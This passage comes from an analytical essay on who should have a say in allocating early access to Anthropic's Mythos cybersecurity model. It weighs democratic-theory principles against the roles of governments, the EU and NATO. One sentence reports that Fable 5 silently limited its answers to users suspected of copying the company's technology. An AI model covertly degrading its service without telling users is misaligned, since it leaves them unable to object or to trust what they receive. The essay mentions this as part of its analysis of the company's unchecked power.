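| People actually affected | Those whose computers turned out safer or less safe because of the list. Nobody could have named them in June, and most are still unknown. |
| People probably affected | Users of software that the 150 make or maintain, in any country, and the people who rely on those users. |
| People possibly affected | Almost everyone, since Anthropic could have picked candidates from anywhere and attackers could turn to any unscanned system. |
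| People with any interest at stake | Competitors of the 150, and criminals who would lose a way in, as well as ordinary users. |
| People with a basic interest at stake | Patients, depositors, and households that need power and water, but not competitors or criminals. |

Of the first three, "probably affected" is the only one an allocator can use when it has to choose. It tends to leave out people whose software nobody has scanned, so here too the allocator should treat missing data as unknown, not as a low probability.

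Criminals are a problem for anyone who would count every interest, because a ransomware gang has a stake in the decision and would always vote against the repairs. Goodin argues in *Democratically Binding* that including too many people does no harm, but his argument covers only people with no stake, who he expects will vote at random and not change the outcome.

Warren (2024), in *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle*, avoids this by counting only essential interests, which are interests in self-development (the chance to build one's abilities) and self-determination (the chance to govern one's own life, alone and with others). Food, shelter, education and security matter for both, while getting a seat at a new film matters for neither. Warren adds that people must not use their say to override others' essential interests, which rules out the gang's claim.

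But people, including the principle's defenders, disagree about which interests are essential, and whoever settles that question largely settles who is in the demos. In *Democracy and Proportionality*, Brighouse and Fleurbaey (2010) want to measure interests by a general theory of social justice, and they name Arrhenius as a defender of the opposite view. Arrhenius points out that you should have no power over what your neighbor reads, even if the neighbor's taste in books disgusts you so much that it seriously lowers your well-being.

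Whelan thought that this kind of dispute starts the regress again, because people would need to vote on who is affected before they could vote on anything else. Arrhenius replies that who is affected is a matter for theory and evidence, so an answer can be correct without a vote. That is true, but someone still has to apply the answer when people disagree, and in June Anthropic would have been the one judging whom it affects.

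For early access, the disagreement over which interests are basic is mainly about the interests of states. Hardly anyone denies that people have a basic interest in working hospitals and access to their savings. But a spy agency can have an interest in flaws staying open so that it can exploit them, and it would probably call that interest basic. The NSA, for example, developed the exploit that the WannaCry attackers later used. An allocator that accepted such an interest as basic would rank a reason to leave hospitals exposed equally with the reasons to protect them.

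### A say in proportion to what is at stake

Even people with basic interests at stake can be affected to very different degrees. One might lose dialysis for a week, while another has to restart a laptop. Brighouse and Fleurbaey propose that each person's power over any decision should be proportional to their stake in it. They regard equal votes as a special case that suits national elections, where citizens' stakes are roughly equal.

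They support this with a small theorem. Let Iᵢ(x) measure how well option x serves person i's interests, and let f be a function that can give extra weight to people who are worse off. In a choice between x and y, each person's vote has weight |f(Iᵢ(x)) − f(Iᵢ(y))|, the difference that the choice makes to that person. If everyone votes for the option that serves them better, x wins exactly when the sum of f(Iᵢ(x)) is greater than the sum of f(Iᵢ(y)), because the total weight behind x is then greater than the total weight behind y. An equal vote, by contrast, can let a large group with little at stake outvote a small group with a lot at stake.

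Suppose that, in the previous section's example of invented countries, attackers have only a 50% chance of finding the flaw on their own. Early access then spares A's 800,000 covered machines 8 million machine-days of expected exposure and adds 7.5 million for B's 500,000. Early access wins by 800,000 to 500,000 if each covered machine gets one vote, but by only 8 million to 7.5 million if votes are weighted by machine-days.

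However, B's owners are far worse off than A's under either option. If a day of exposure counts just 10% more for them, their total rises to 8.25 million, which is enough to decide against early access. Brighouse and Fleurbaey allow any finite degree of priority for the worse-off, so their principle does not settle this case until someone chooses how much priority to give. That is a serious limitation where the gains and losses are close, but it matters less where one group has a hundred times as much at stake as another, and an allocator may well face many such choices.

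One objection is that anyone who could measure stakes this precisely would already know the best decision and would not need a vote. Brighouse and Fleurbaey answer that stakes show how much a decision matters to a person, while voting shows which option serves that person's interest. This answer works well for a new road, where residents know whether they want it. It works less well here, because whether B gains from early access depends on the chance that attackers would have found the flaw anyway, and a patient in Nairobi can't estimate that any better than Anthropic can. The patient's clinic does know which program holds its records, how long it takes to install a fix, and what happens on the ward when the system goes down. For this kind of decision, outsiders may contribute more by sharing what they know than by voting.

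The theorem also requires a separate measure of stakes for each pair of options, so a single estimate of how much Project Glasswing affects Peru is too coarse. A depositor in Lima may have a great deal at stake in whether the supplier of their bank's software gets the model, but nothing in the choice between giving it to a Belgian power company and giving it to a Dutch one.

Proportional say can also reduce a group's power. Lagerspetz observes that the principle excludes people as well as including them, and that rights based on interests need not be equal. When the US government restricted Mythos 5 to trusted American organizations in late June, it in effect gave American interests all the weight. The proportional view would give Americans a large share of the say, because they have many computers to protect, but far less than all of it.

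### Whether exclusion is what went wrong

All of this assumes that the outsiders' complaint is about being left out of the decision. In *Against the Principle of All Affected Interests*, Miklósi (2012) argues that inequality sometimes fully explains what seems wrong about being affected without having a say.

One way to test this is to imagine that Kenya had its own frontier AI company, which drew up its own list and changed the risks for Americans just as Anthropic changed the risks for Kenyans. Neither country would have a say in the other's list, but much of the original complaint would disappear, because each could protect its own people and would have a reason to treat the other well. So Miklósi seems to be right about much of the complaint. In June the United States could cut off a bank in Milan with a single order, and Italy had no comparable power over American banks. But inequality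 doesn't seem to explain all of the complaint. Even if the two countries were equal, a Kenyan clinic that installs fixes slowly would be in more danger after an American patch came out, and nobody would have consulted it.

If the problem is inequality, outsiders should ask for more suppliers or more engineers of their own. Either would help them a lot, while a seat on an advisory board would do little.

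*Defining the demos* (2012) shifts the question from who makes a decision to what anyone may permissibly do. Fung and Gray report a related worry from the political theorist Anna Stilz, who argues that a vote can be poor protection for important interests. Minorities may lack the numbers to win, and people in a very large electorate may lack the information to use their votes well. Both problems apply to a worldwide vote on early access. People in countries that patch slowly could easily lose to people in countries that patch fast, who gain from each fix and bear little of the risk.

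The best-known objection to the principle that being affected by a decision gives a right to a say in it concerns freedom. Robert Nozick imagined four men proposing to the same woman. Her answer will change all their lives, but nobody thinks the five of them should vote on it. Warren and Arrhenius both reply that her interest in choosing whom to marry is basic enough to outweigh the men's interests. Arrhenius adds that people can have influence without having a vote, so the suitors may try to persuade her, for example by sending poems.

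Anthropic could borrow Nozick's argument, since the model belongs to it. Valentini's *Who Should Decide?* (2024) separates the question of who should decide from the question of how they should decide. In its example, Marc alone should decide which charity gets his money, because it is his, but he ought to consider how important each charity's work is and how well it does it. Affected interests often bear on how a decision should be made without settling who should make it. Ownership likewise gives Anthropic a reason not to let outsiders vote on who gets its product, but no reason to ignore them. Its reason is weaker than a woman's reason for not letting her suitors vote on whom she marries, and a patch, unlike Marc's gift, can raise strangers' risks.

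Valentini also describes cases in which an affected interest should hardly count. Candidates for a university post are deeply affected by who gets it, but the hiring committee's job is to find the best teacher and researcher. It should treat the candidates fairly but not weigh how much each wants the job. Similarly, a security firm applying for early access may badly want the model because its rivals have it. An allocator whose purpose is defense should give that desire little weight and ask how many people the firm would protect.

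Private generosity can raise the same problem as private power. Fung and Gray summarize a chapter by Emma Saunders-Hastings and Rob Reich on the Gates Foundation's work against AIDS in Botswana. The foundation gave about $100 million, and deaths from AIDS fell significantly, but infant mortality rose and maternal mortality spiked. Some critics say the well-paid AIDS jobs drew doctors and nurses away from primary care. That explanation is disputed, and we can't conclude from this case that consultation would have prevented the harm. Still, a donor would have good reason to consult local health workers, who were well placed to notice if colleagues were leaving.

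### A new electorate for every decision, at speed and in secret

Whelan objected that the principle would require a different electorate for each decision. The June expansion could therefore need 150 electorates, one for each admission. For a payment network, the electorate would be its users. For a maker of water-plant controls, it would be the households supplied by the plants that use them.

Arrhenius replies that the principle is an ideal for judging procedures and need not be a procedure itself. Utilitarians can compare laws by their effect on well-being without calculating it before every act. Warren adds that many bodies, including UN agencies and treaty organizations, already deal with a single issue across borders. Fung and Gray quote Dahl's count of 1,467 political entities in the New York metropolitan region, so people can evidently live with many overlapping electorates. Still,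 most of those are permanent bodies with offices and budgets, and nothing like them exists for the users of a particular software library.

The need for speed and secrecy is harder to get around. Anthropic's June expansion took several weeks to prepare, and a worldwide vote would take far longer, with attackers still at work in the meantime. A public debate about whether a certain supplier needs urgent help would also show attackers where to look, and the people who knew about the PHP flaws had tried hard to avoid doing that.

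These are good reasons not to hold a vote on named organizations, but much weaker reasons not to hear outsiders on the eligibility rules. A rule such as "give priority to suppliers whose failure would stop hospitals from treating patients" reveals no flaw, and an allocator can discuss it months before having a model to give out. The allocator can also explain its particular choices later, once most owners have installed the fixes and there is less need for secrecy.

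Valentini reaches a similar view by comparing two votes held in 2016. As an Italian living in Britain, she could not vote in the referendum on leaving the European Union or in the US presidential election. The American result probably mattered more to her, but she felt more wronged by her exclusion from the British vote. Part of her explanation is that Britain could easily have let long-term residents vote, while the United States could not have run an election for the whole world. She concludes that decision-makers should take the interests of those affected into account almost everywhere in politics, and that whether this should mean a vote or something else depends on the circumstances.

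The other part of her explanation is that Britain had changed the terms on which she moved there. The same complaint gives some outsiders an additional claim. A foreign company that reorganized its security work around Mythos 5 and lost it three days later under the export order could complain that someone had changed the terms without asking. The Nairobi clinic never had any terms, so its claim has to rest on being affected.

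### What an allocator can act on

People can influence a decision in weaker ways than by voting on it. Fung and Gray mention rules that require decision-makers to review how their decisions affect people's interests. They also describe a modest use of the principle as a tripwire. If a decision damages the important interests of someone who has no way to influence it, that is a reason to investigate. The investigation may find that the real problem is one of rights or inequality.

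The version of the principle that survives the objections is narrower than Goodin's. It covers people whose basic interests a decision will probably affect, judged by how they would fare under each available option. It gives them a claim to consideration in proportion to their stakes, and in some cases to a hearing, but not to a vote. In June, everyone who relied on software made by the 150, in any country, had a claim to consideration. Those who had a lot at stake and knew things Anthropic didn't, such as hospital networks and the regulators of small lenders, had a claim to a hearing. If anyone owed compensation, it was only to people whom the decision left worse off.

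For the allocator, this means comparing its list with real alternatives, as in the seven steps, because almost any list looks good beside doing nothing. It also means at least the following work:

- **Weigh how badly people would suffer as well as how many.** Anthropic's June estimate counted the people whom a major attack could affect, and a count like that treats a day without email the same as a day without dialysis.
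- **Ask before fixing the rules.** The useful questions are about things outsiders know, such as which supplier they could least afford to lose. Asking whether they approve of Project Glasswing would produce little that anyone could use.
- **Answer what people said.** The allocator should record what it heard and what it changed as a result, or why it changed nothing.

The last item matters most, because any allocator can say that it considered everybody. Anthropic did not say which foreign governments it had talked to before the June expansion, so a health ministry in Nairobi could not find out whether anyone had considered its hospitals and put others first, or had not considered them at all.

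## Deciding whether outsiders are governed or only affected

Suppose Anthropic rejects a Nairobi hospital's application for Mythos, while a hospital in Milan loses the model because the US government forbids Anthropic to serve any foreign national, as it did in June. Both hospitals end up without the model and face the same attackers, so if only the effects mattered, their complaints would be equally strong. But the hospital in Milan seems to have an extra complaint, because a government used its power to take the model away from it.

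People affected by a decision have a claim to consideration and sometimes to a hearing, while people governed by it may have a claim to much more, including a vote. Political theorists disagree about what separates being governed from being affected, and the two hospitals are useful for comparing their answers.

### Having to obey a rule

The all-subjected principle gives a say only to people bound by a decision-maker's rules or force. The argument for it is that people who have to obey a rule should have a part in making it, because otherwise others are running their lives. People are bound by a rule if someone could hold them to account for breaking it. Suffering because others obey the rule isn't enough.

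On this test, the Nairobi hospital has no claim to a say, because Anthropic has not ordered it to do anything. If Anthropic had admitted the hospital to the program, the program's security requirements would have bound it, but only because it had chosen to apply.

It is unclear whether the June order governed the Milan hospital or only affected it. The order was about foreign nationals, but Anthropic had to obey it. It would bind the hospital itself only if the United States could penalize the hospital for getting the model some other way, such as through an American partner's account. Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States have a better claim to count as governed, because they live under US law and the order applied to them at work.

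States sometimes bind people abroad. In a chapter of Fung and Gray's *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (2024), Goodin points out that states have long claimed the right to prosecute anyone who counterfeits their currency, wherever it happens, and that many now claim the same right over terrorism. Strictly applied, the principle would give people all over the world a vote on those laws.

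A more serious problem is that the principle leaves out a lot of harm. A country whose factories poison the air across the border has not ordered its neighbors to do anything, so the neighbors get no say. *Enfranchising all subjected* concludes that even the best reading of the principle has serious difficulties, and that the all-affected principle must supplement it. That seems right for early access, since most of the danger to outsiders comes from attackers and unpatched machines, and hardly any from orders they must obey.

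### Coercion across a border

Abizadeh (2008), in *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion*, starts from coercion and reaches a conclusion that few governments would accept:

1. A democratic state must justify its coercion to everyone it coerces.
2. Border controls coerce foreigners as well as citizens.
3. A democratic state must therefore justify its border controls to foreigners too.

The first step rests on the value of autonomy, meaning people's control over their own lives. Abizadeh borrows the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that autonomy requires the mental capacity to make plans, an adequate range of worthwhile options, and independence from other people's will. Coercion always damages independence, even when it leaves the other two intact. For example, a slave whose kind master offers plenty of good options is still not independent.

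To "justify" coercion here, a state must let the people it coerces take part in the decision, in person or through representatives, as free and equal participants. Good reasons are not enough, so even a wise ban would fall short if the government imposed it without letting those people take part. Abizadeh would give a larger say to people with more at stake, but only if the state is already coercing them. A patient's need for dialysis, however urgent, does not count as coercion.

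The philosopher David Miller replied in *Why Immigration Controls Are Not Coercive* (2010) that border controls prevent people from doing something without coercing them. Mendoza (2020) explains in *Crimmigration and the Ethics of Migration* that, for Miller, a border stops people from doing one specific thing and leaves their other options open. Abizadeh (2010) discusses Miller's example in *Democratic Legitimacy and State Coercion*. Jane tells Peter that she won't come along if he goes to a certain Thai restaurant, but he can go elsewhere with her, so she has not coerced him.

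Abizadeh answers by changing the threat. If Jane says she will kill Peter or lock him up for going to that restaurant, she is coercing him because she is threatening force, even though he can still eat anywhere else. This is a good answer, and it also explains why a law against murder is coercive even though it leaves people plenty of other things to do.

But Abizadeh's argument supports the Milan hospital's claim less strongly than a migrant's. Border guards use force on the migrant, whereas the June order threatened Anthropic and not the hospital. Abizadeh does not settle whether a state can coerce people by removing an option in advance without using force on them. A comparison with ferries suggests that it can. A government that fines ferry companies for carrying foreigners keeps those foreigners out as surely as a fence would, so it seems to owe them a justification even though it gave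 its orders to the companies. The June order therefore probably did coerce foreign customers, although Abizadeh's own argument does not go that far.

*Democratic Legitimacy and Coercively Enforced Borders* proposes a narrower rule, under which a state owes democratic justification only to people it coerces involuntarily and indefinitely. The June ban lasted 18 days, so it might not count as indefinite. But on the first day nobody in Milan could know when it would end, and 18 days is a long time for a hospital trying to fix a flaw before attackers exploit it.

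### When refusing a benefit becomes a threat

It is tempting to say that Anthropic coerces the Nairobi hospital too if no other model will do. Abizadeh's definition of a threat shows why that is usually wrong. A threat subjects someone to coercion only if it meets these conditions:

1. One party tells another that it will cause a certain outcome if the other does a certain thing.
2. The other party believes that doing the thing and suffering the outcome would be worse than not doing it and avoiding the outcome.
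3. The first party makes the threat for that reason.
4. The other party believes that the first can and will carry it out.

If the outcome is physical force, meeting all four conditions is enough for coercion. In a footnote, Abizadeh adds two other outcomes that would also be enough: leaving people without an adequate range of options that they would otherwise have had, and removing an option that is fundamental to their plans.

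A flat refusal doesn't meet the first condition because it comes with no demand. If Anthropic says no and nothing the hospital does will change that decision, Anthropic isn't trying to steer the hospital. The refusal may still be unfair, and it may have terrible results. The lack of a substitute makes those results worse, but it doesn't turn the refusal into a threat.

The answer can change when the refusal comes with a demand. Suppose Anthropic offers to admit the hospital only if it moves its patient records to a particular cloud company. If another model would do the job, the hospital can decline, and the demand is ordinary bargaining. If no other model would, and going without would leave patients with nowhere safe to get treatment, the demand may be coercive. Miller's view of such cases is close to this, since according to Abizadeh, Miller accepts that even a purely preventive law needs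 democratic justification if it leaves people without an adequate range of options.

Not every condition is suspect. Requiring the hospital to keep the model secure protects everyone from whoever might steal it. A hospital that can't afford the necessary security has a good reason to ask for help, but Anthropic is not coercing it by requiring that security.

The timing of a substitute also matters. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself* cited estimates in June 2026 that China's leading models were three to eight months behind the most advanced American ones. On those estimates, the Nairobi hospital could probably get a comparable model elsewhere within a year. But attackers could get that model at the same time, and the hospital would then lack the head start that makes early access valuable.

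### Living at someone else's discretion

Republican political theory, which is unrelated to the US party, offers a different test. Its best-known defenders include the philosophers Philip Pettit and James Bohman. It holds that people are wronged by domination, which means being exposed to someone else's unchecked power, even if nobody ever uses that power against them.

In a chapter in the same volume as Goodin's, Sean Gray gives the example of the United States passing a law that would send heavy pollution into Canada, then deciding not to carry it out. No Canadian gets sick, but the United States could change its mind at any time, and Gray thinks Canadians can object to this power over them. By contrast, someone who doesn't get a job or has a marriage proposal refused may be badly disappointed without being dominated, because they can still run their own life.

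On this view, the Milan hospital had a complaint before the June ban and still has one now that the government has lifted it, because the government could have cut the hospital off in May and could do so again next week. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, reportedly drew a similar lesson, warning other G7 leaders that the ban showed the danger of relying on US models.

Companies can have this kind of power too. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that, shortly before the order, Anthropic apologized because Fable 5 had been silently limiting its answers to users suspected of trying to copy the company's technology. Even if the limits were justified, customers who don't know about them can't object to them or switch to another supplier.

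Dependence on a supplier becomes domination when leaving is very hard and nothing stops the supplier from changing the terms as it likes. A town's only water company does not dominate the residents if a regulator controls its prices and it can't cut off a house without notice. A backup model from OpenAI would reduce Anthropic's power over the Milan hospital, but not the US government's. For protection against the government, the hospital needs a supplier outside the United States or legal limits on what the government can do.

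Similarly, one refusal does not show that Anthropic dominates the Nairobi hospital. The case for domination would be much stronger if no other supplier could meet the hospital's needs, Anthropic kept its criteria secret, and the hospital had nobody to appeal to.

Gray criticizes the all-affected principle because someone has to judge, case by case, how large an effect is large enough. The republican test has much the same problem, because domination also comes in degrees and someone has to judge how many checks on power are enough. But the republican test is easier to apply. Checking whether a company has an appeals process takes an afternoon, while estimating a patient's stake in a list of 150 organizations may be impossible.

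The test also does not lead straight to a vote. Gray reserves an equal say for victims of a separate wrong, usurpation, in which someone makes decisions that were other people's to make. The example is a technocrat who serves everyone's interests perfectly without consulting them. Neither Anthropic nor the US government makes decisions in the hospitals' name or takes on duties for them, so "usurpation" describes neither act well. The remedy for domination here is to limit the power, and a vote is only one way to do that.

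### Keeping the vote within the state

*The boundary problem in democratic theory* (Song, 2012) argues that both the all-affected principle and the coercion principle would damage democracy. For Song, democracy requires political equality, which means equal rights and a real chance to use them. It also requires solidarity, because people who care nothing for one another won't compromise or pay for one another's schooling. States have courts that enforce rights, institutions in which trust can grow, and representatives who know whom they answer to. A worldwide electorate would give each person very little influence, and an electorate formed for a single decision would have no time to build trust.

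Some of the evidence for this is weak. Song cites studies that found the highest voter turnout in small countries such as Malta. But the main difference was between very small countries and the rest, so the studies give little reason to favor an electorate as large as the American one. The argument about representatives is better. Kenyans who think their health ministry has neglected hospital security know whom to vote against, but it's hard to see how anyone could vote out a representative of "everyone affected by Mythos".

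Song ties the right to vote to territory more than to nationality, and is open to letting noncitizens vote in the country where they live if this does not undermine equality among its existing citizens. An Indian engineer at Anthropic's San Francisco office might therefore have a claim to vote in US elections, but staff at the hospital in Milan would not.

Song suggests remedies short of a vote for people outside the country. States could sign treaties that limit the harm they do to one another's people. The United States could, for instance, promise Italy not to cut off Italian hospitals without notice. A legislature could also let foreign representatives speak before it decides, and randomly chosen citizens of several countries could meet to discuss a shared problem.

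Song's approach depends on the more powerful country agreeing, and Song admits that it may offer only a token role. The theory also offers less guidance on companies. Anthropic has no citizens, and American voters never gave it a mandate to choose the world's early defenders. Under Song's approach, the Nairobi hospital would have to take its case to the Kenyan government, which would then have to persuade the US government or Anthropic.

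### Whether it is only a choice about a product

Anthropic could reply that it is only deciding what to do with its own product, which is a good answer to anyone who demands a vote on who its customers are. The US government can't give this reply, because it doesn't own the model, and the June order overrode Anthropic's choice of customers.

How far the reply protects Anthropic depends on how the Nairobi hospital came to be exposed:

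- **Nobody with access has examined the hospital's records system.** Refusing the hospital leaves its flaws as they were, and the reply is at its strongest.
- **A partner publishes a fix for a program the hospital uses.** If the hospital patches slowly, it may now be in more danger than before. Owning the model doesn't excuse Anthropic from considering that risk, just as owning a car entitles you to refuse people a lift but not to drive however you like.
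- **Anthropic learns of a serious flaw in the hospital's system and tells nobody who could fix it.** It would then be withholding a warning as well as a product. A private warning would cost it little and would not require it to give the hospital the model.

Even in the first case, the choice has consequences that most sales decisions don't. If attackers will have similar models within a year, deciding who gets this one early also determines who will face those attackers unprepared. Anthropic may have the right to make that choice, but it is still accountable for how it chooses.

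### What an allocator can do without settling the theory

Applied to the two hospitals, the tests give these results:

| Test | Anthropic turns down the Nairobi hospital | The US government bars Anthropic from serving any foreign national |
|---|---|---|
| All-subjected principle | No say, because nobody has given the hospital an order | A say for the company and its foreign staff in the US, and for customers abroad only if the order binds them too |
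| Coercion (Abizadeh) | No coercion, unless Anthropic makes a demand and the hospital has no adequate alternative | Coerces the company, and probably foreign customers, who should then take part in the decision |
| Domination (republican) | Domination only if the hospital depends on Anthropic and nothing checks Anthropic's choice | Domination of customers who depend on the model, for as long as the government can act unchecked |
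| State-bounded demos (Song) | No vote, but the hospital can turn to its own government | No vote for people abroad, but treaties or a chance to speak |

The Nairobi hospital doesn't get a vote on its own application under any of the tests. Under all of them, the government's ban needs more justification than the company's refusal, though the tests differ on who can demand it. An official considering another ban therefore can't defend it by pointing out that companies turn customers away every day.

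The tests also support many of the same safeguards. A government can publish its grounds, give notice when the danger allows, and let the company and foreign governments challenge the order. It can limit the ban to the people it is worried about, which in June would have spared the hospital in Milan. A company can publish its criteria, give reasons for refusing an applicant, and avoid demands unrelated to security. Republicans would value these steps because they limit discretion, and Abizadeh would see some of them as a small start on the participation that coercion requires.

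An allocator that rejects all four theories may still find these safeguards worthwhile. The Council on Foreign Relations article argues from American self-interest that the government and the companies should decide on restrictions openly and consistently, because allies won't adopt models they might lose without warning. The Nairobi hospital would at least know why Anthropic had said no and what it could change before applying again, although the safeguards would not get it into the program.

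## Finding someone who can speak for the people affected

Anthropic could hear from one hospital in Nairobi, but not from every hospital, lender and water company that its list affects, so someone has to speak for most of them. Governments, alliances, financial regulators, UN forums and civil-society groups all had some claim to that role in 2026. Most of them took part in discussions about powerful AI, but hardly any had power over an allocation, meaning they could put an organization on the list, keep one off, or delay the list until someone answered an objection. Officials tend to announce that a group has been included in a discussion as if this gave it that kind of power.

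### National governments

A government is the obvious first choice. It covers everyone in its territory, and where elections are free, those people can vote it out. It may also have a cybersecurity agency that knows which software the country's hospitals run.

The UK gained the most from this route. Its AI Security Institute, a state body that tests advanced models, received Mythos Preview and published an evaluation in April, according to Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026). British banks reportedly got access the same month. Kenya and the UK belong to the same loose international network for sharing information about AI risks, but no Kenyan body is known to have received the model. Having an institute that could test the model probably helped the UK get access, which puts countries that can't afford one at a disadvantage.

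Governments don't always want what their people want. Before a UN conference on AI in July, organizers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026) reports that governments were the only group to put capacity-building (help with skills, equipment and institutions) first. Most other groups put safety first. The submissions came only from those who chose to write, and a ranking of broad themes doesn't show which supplier a clinic most needs to keep. Still, an allocator shouldn't assume that a health ministry would give the same answers as its patients.

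Governments that hack other countries also have an interest in some flaws staying unfixed. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* that US agencies including the NSA have been testing Mythos for digital espionage as well as defense. A government that hacks others could nominate its spy agency as a defender, or advise against admitting a supplier whose product its spies exploit, and the allocator would have little chance of noticing.

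Consultation is also risky for the government. A Kenyan official who tells Anthropic which public systems are weakest gives a foreign company a list of targets, and OpenAI has already shared details of its partners with the US authorities. An allocator can reduce both risks by asking which services matter most and who supplies them, without asking where the flaws are or revealing any unfixed ones.

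The G7 summit at Évian, held from 15 to 17 June, shows that a government's presence at a meeting can do little for its people. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes how France involved Kenya, India, Brazil, Egypt and South Korea as partner countries and brought executives from Anthropic and OpenAI to a working lunch with the leaders. At the time, the US order still barred every foreign national from Mythos 5. The AI talks centered on supply chains, incident sharing and infrastructure. Kenya's government was at the same summit as the people who draw up the lists, but no Kenyan hospital is known to have gained access as a result.

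### Governments that may not speak for their people

An allocator might try to solve part of this problem by working only with governments that are democratic enough. It would then have to decide which governments qualify, but political scientists disagree about how to measure democracy, and measuring it is hardest while a country is changing. If a close US ally began jailing journalists, Anthropic would have to demote the ally or ignore its own rule. If two rival governments claimed the same country, helping either would mean taking a side, and helping neither would leave the country's computers no better protected. Powerful states that failed the test would also demand what their smaller neighbors had received.

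Anthropic lacks the standing to certify governments, however careful it is, because nobody gave it that authority and the people who would suffer from its mistakes can't remove it. A simpler rule, such as serving credible defenders of the common good first, still requires the same judgment but makes it harder to see. A company in San Francisco may think of a credible defender as a firm whose software millions of Americans use, while a depositor in Lima may think of Peru's cybersecurity agency.

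That argument is convincing about grading governments, but a company should still consider what a government would do with the model. Under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, companies should avoid contributing to abuses and check whether they might. If Anthropic gave Mythos to an interior ministry that it knew was hacking dissidents, it would share the blame. Refusing that ministry requires evidence about one user, which is much easier to get and defend than a ranking of the world's political systems.

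Ranking governments would also hurt people who didn't choose their rulers. Patients in a dictatorship need working hospitals as much as anyone. An allocator can talk to a hospital network there without treating the government as the patients' representative.

UN recognition doesn't settle contested cases either. After the 2021 coup in Myanmar, the ousted government's ambassador kept the country's UN seat but couldn't get a patch installed in a Yangon hospital, because the army had taken over the ministries. Taiwan's elected government, by contrast, runs its own ministries but has no UN seat. In both places, an allocator could get repairs to people through software makers and hospital networks without deciding which government is the rightful one.

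### The European Union

The EU tried harder than any other bloc to get a say, and its attempt is the best documented. By 3 June it had announced that, after talks, Anthropic was offering it access to Mythos. Press reports soon listed ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, among the recipients. The US export order came on 12 June. Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*, reports that ENISA was cut off while Dragos and Cisco, both American, kept the older Mythos Preview. A foreign partner therefore couldn't count on having the older model to fall back on, as some early partners did.

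On 10 September a European Commission spokesman confirmed that ENISA had Mythos 5 and was testing it, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). Selected partners had received the model three months earlier, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026). BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l'UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) mentions five months of negotiations in its headline and reports that Anthropic had launched the stronger Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, but that ENISA didn't get it.

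The delay took up a substantial part of the head start. In July, ENISA (2026) expected open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to reach a similar level within nine to twelve months, between April and July 2027. If the head start began in April 2026, it would last twelve to fifteen months, and ENISA spent about five of them without Anthropic's model, apart perhaps from a few days in June. Its existing access to OpenAI's latest models reduced the loss. The agency also thought that skilled experts could get comparable results with existing models.

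According to Fox and Lion's *NATO uses up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens a month* (2026), ENISA used OpenAI's models to find four flaws in software that EU institutions use, and fixes for all four have been released. In a separate review that used several models on 27 software projects, maintainers confirmed 95% of 88 suspected flaws. People outside Europe can benefit from those fixes if they run the same programs, but they had no say in which programs ENISA checked.

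Unlike the other blocs and forums, the EU also has legal power over an American developer. The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sets out the powers the Commission has under the EU's AI Act from 2 August. For the most capable models, the Commission can demand access to run its own evaluations, require measures against risks, and impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. It can also ask a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market.

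These powers can be used to inspect or stop a model, but not to get Mythos to a hospital in Milan. A withdrawal would take it away from the hospitals that had it. The powers may have strengthened the EU's position in the talks, since they took effect less than six weeks before ENISA's access was confirmed, but the timing is weak evidence of that. The Commission's spokesman credited constructive engagement with Anthropic.

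The Commission offers only advice on allocation itself. In its action plan, it complains that foreign companies and authorities decide on access through opaque processes, and it promises a "Blueprint" by the end of 2026. The Blueprint will set out criteria for admitting European organizations, including public authorities, infrastructure operators and researchers, and steps to take if a company or a foreign government withdraws access. It will put no new obligations on developers, so Anthropic could ignore it. If Anthropic followed it, though, European public officials would set some of the criteria that the company now sets alone.

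The EU speaks for about 450 million people and leaves out everyone else. The action plan acknowledges that releasing a model in one country can affect infrastructure worldwide, but its access criteria are for Europeans. It also aims to build up Europe's AI industry, which gives the Commission a reason to recommend a European security firm over an Indian one that protects more people.

### NATO

Before NATO's summit in Ankara on 7 and 8 July, European allies were frustrated that Washington decided which of them could use the strongest models. Stanciuc, citing Politico, reports that only a few countries, including the UK, had at first been allowed to run evaluations, and that the US had since swung between export controls and wider access for allies. Estonia's cyber ambassador, Helen Popp, argued that allies could use every capability available to their adversaries if they moved first. The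 dispute was expected to be discussed informally at the summit and hardly appear on the official agenda.

Every ally has a say in NATO's decisions because NATO decides by consensus. But this gives Estonia no control over a model that belongs to an American company and falls under American export law, so the allies could only ask for access.

NATO as an organization has done better than some of its members. In November, OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* announced that the alliance's communications agency was giving NATO's core institutions access to advanced cybersecurity models, and that NATO had used up to 300 billion tokens a month. That is heavy use, but it doesn't show how many flaws anyone fixed. The work protects military and alliance networks, so a hospital in an allied country benefits only if it runs the same software.

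An allocator that treated NATO as speaking for the democratic world would leave out most of the people its choices affect, including those in democracies such as India and Brazil. It would also take advice on civilian defense from a military alliance, some of whose members run large hacking programs. Access hasn't always required NATO membership, either. Ukraine isn't a member, but its digital ministry uses OpenAI's program to defend civilian infrastructure.

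### Aligning with a superpower or working together

Countries that are neither superpowers nor members of a strong bloc have less to bargain with. Chatham House describes two options for middle powers, countries with some international weight but no frontier AI industry to match America's or China's. One is alignment, in which a country offers public data, energy or preferential treatment to the US, China or one of their companies in return for access. The other is coordination, in which middle powers share information about threats, build joint emergency teams and negotiate as a group.

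The next model as strong as Mythos will probably come from the US or China, so a small country may get protection sooner by aligning with one of them than by organizing with countries that also lack such a model. Chatham House prefers coordination among small countries, mainly because alignment doesn't guarantee access to the best models in a crisis.

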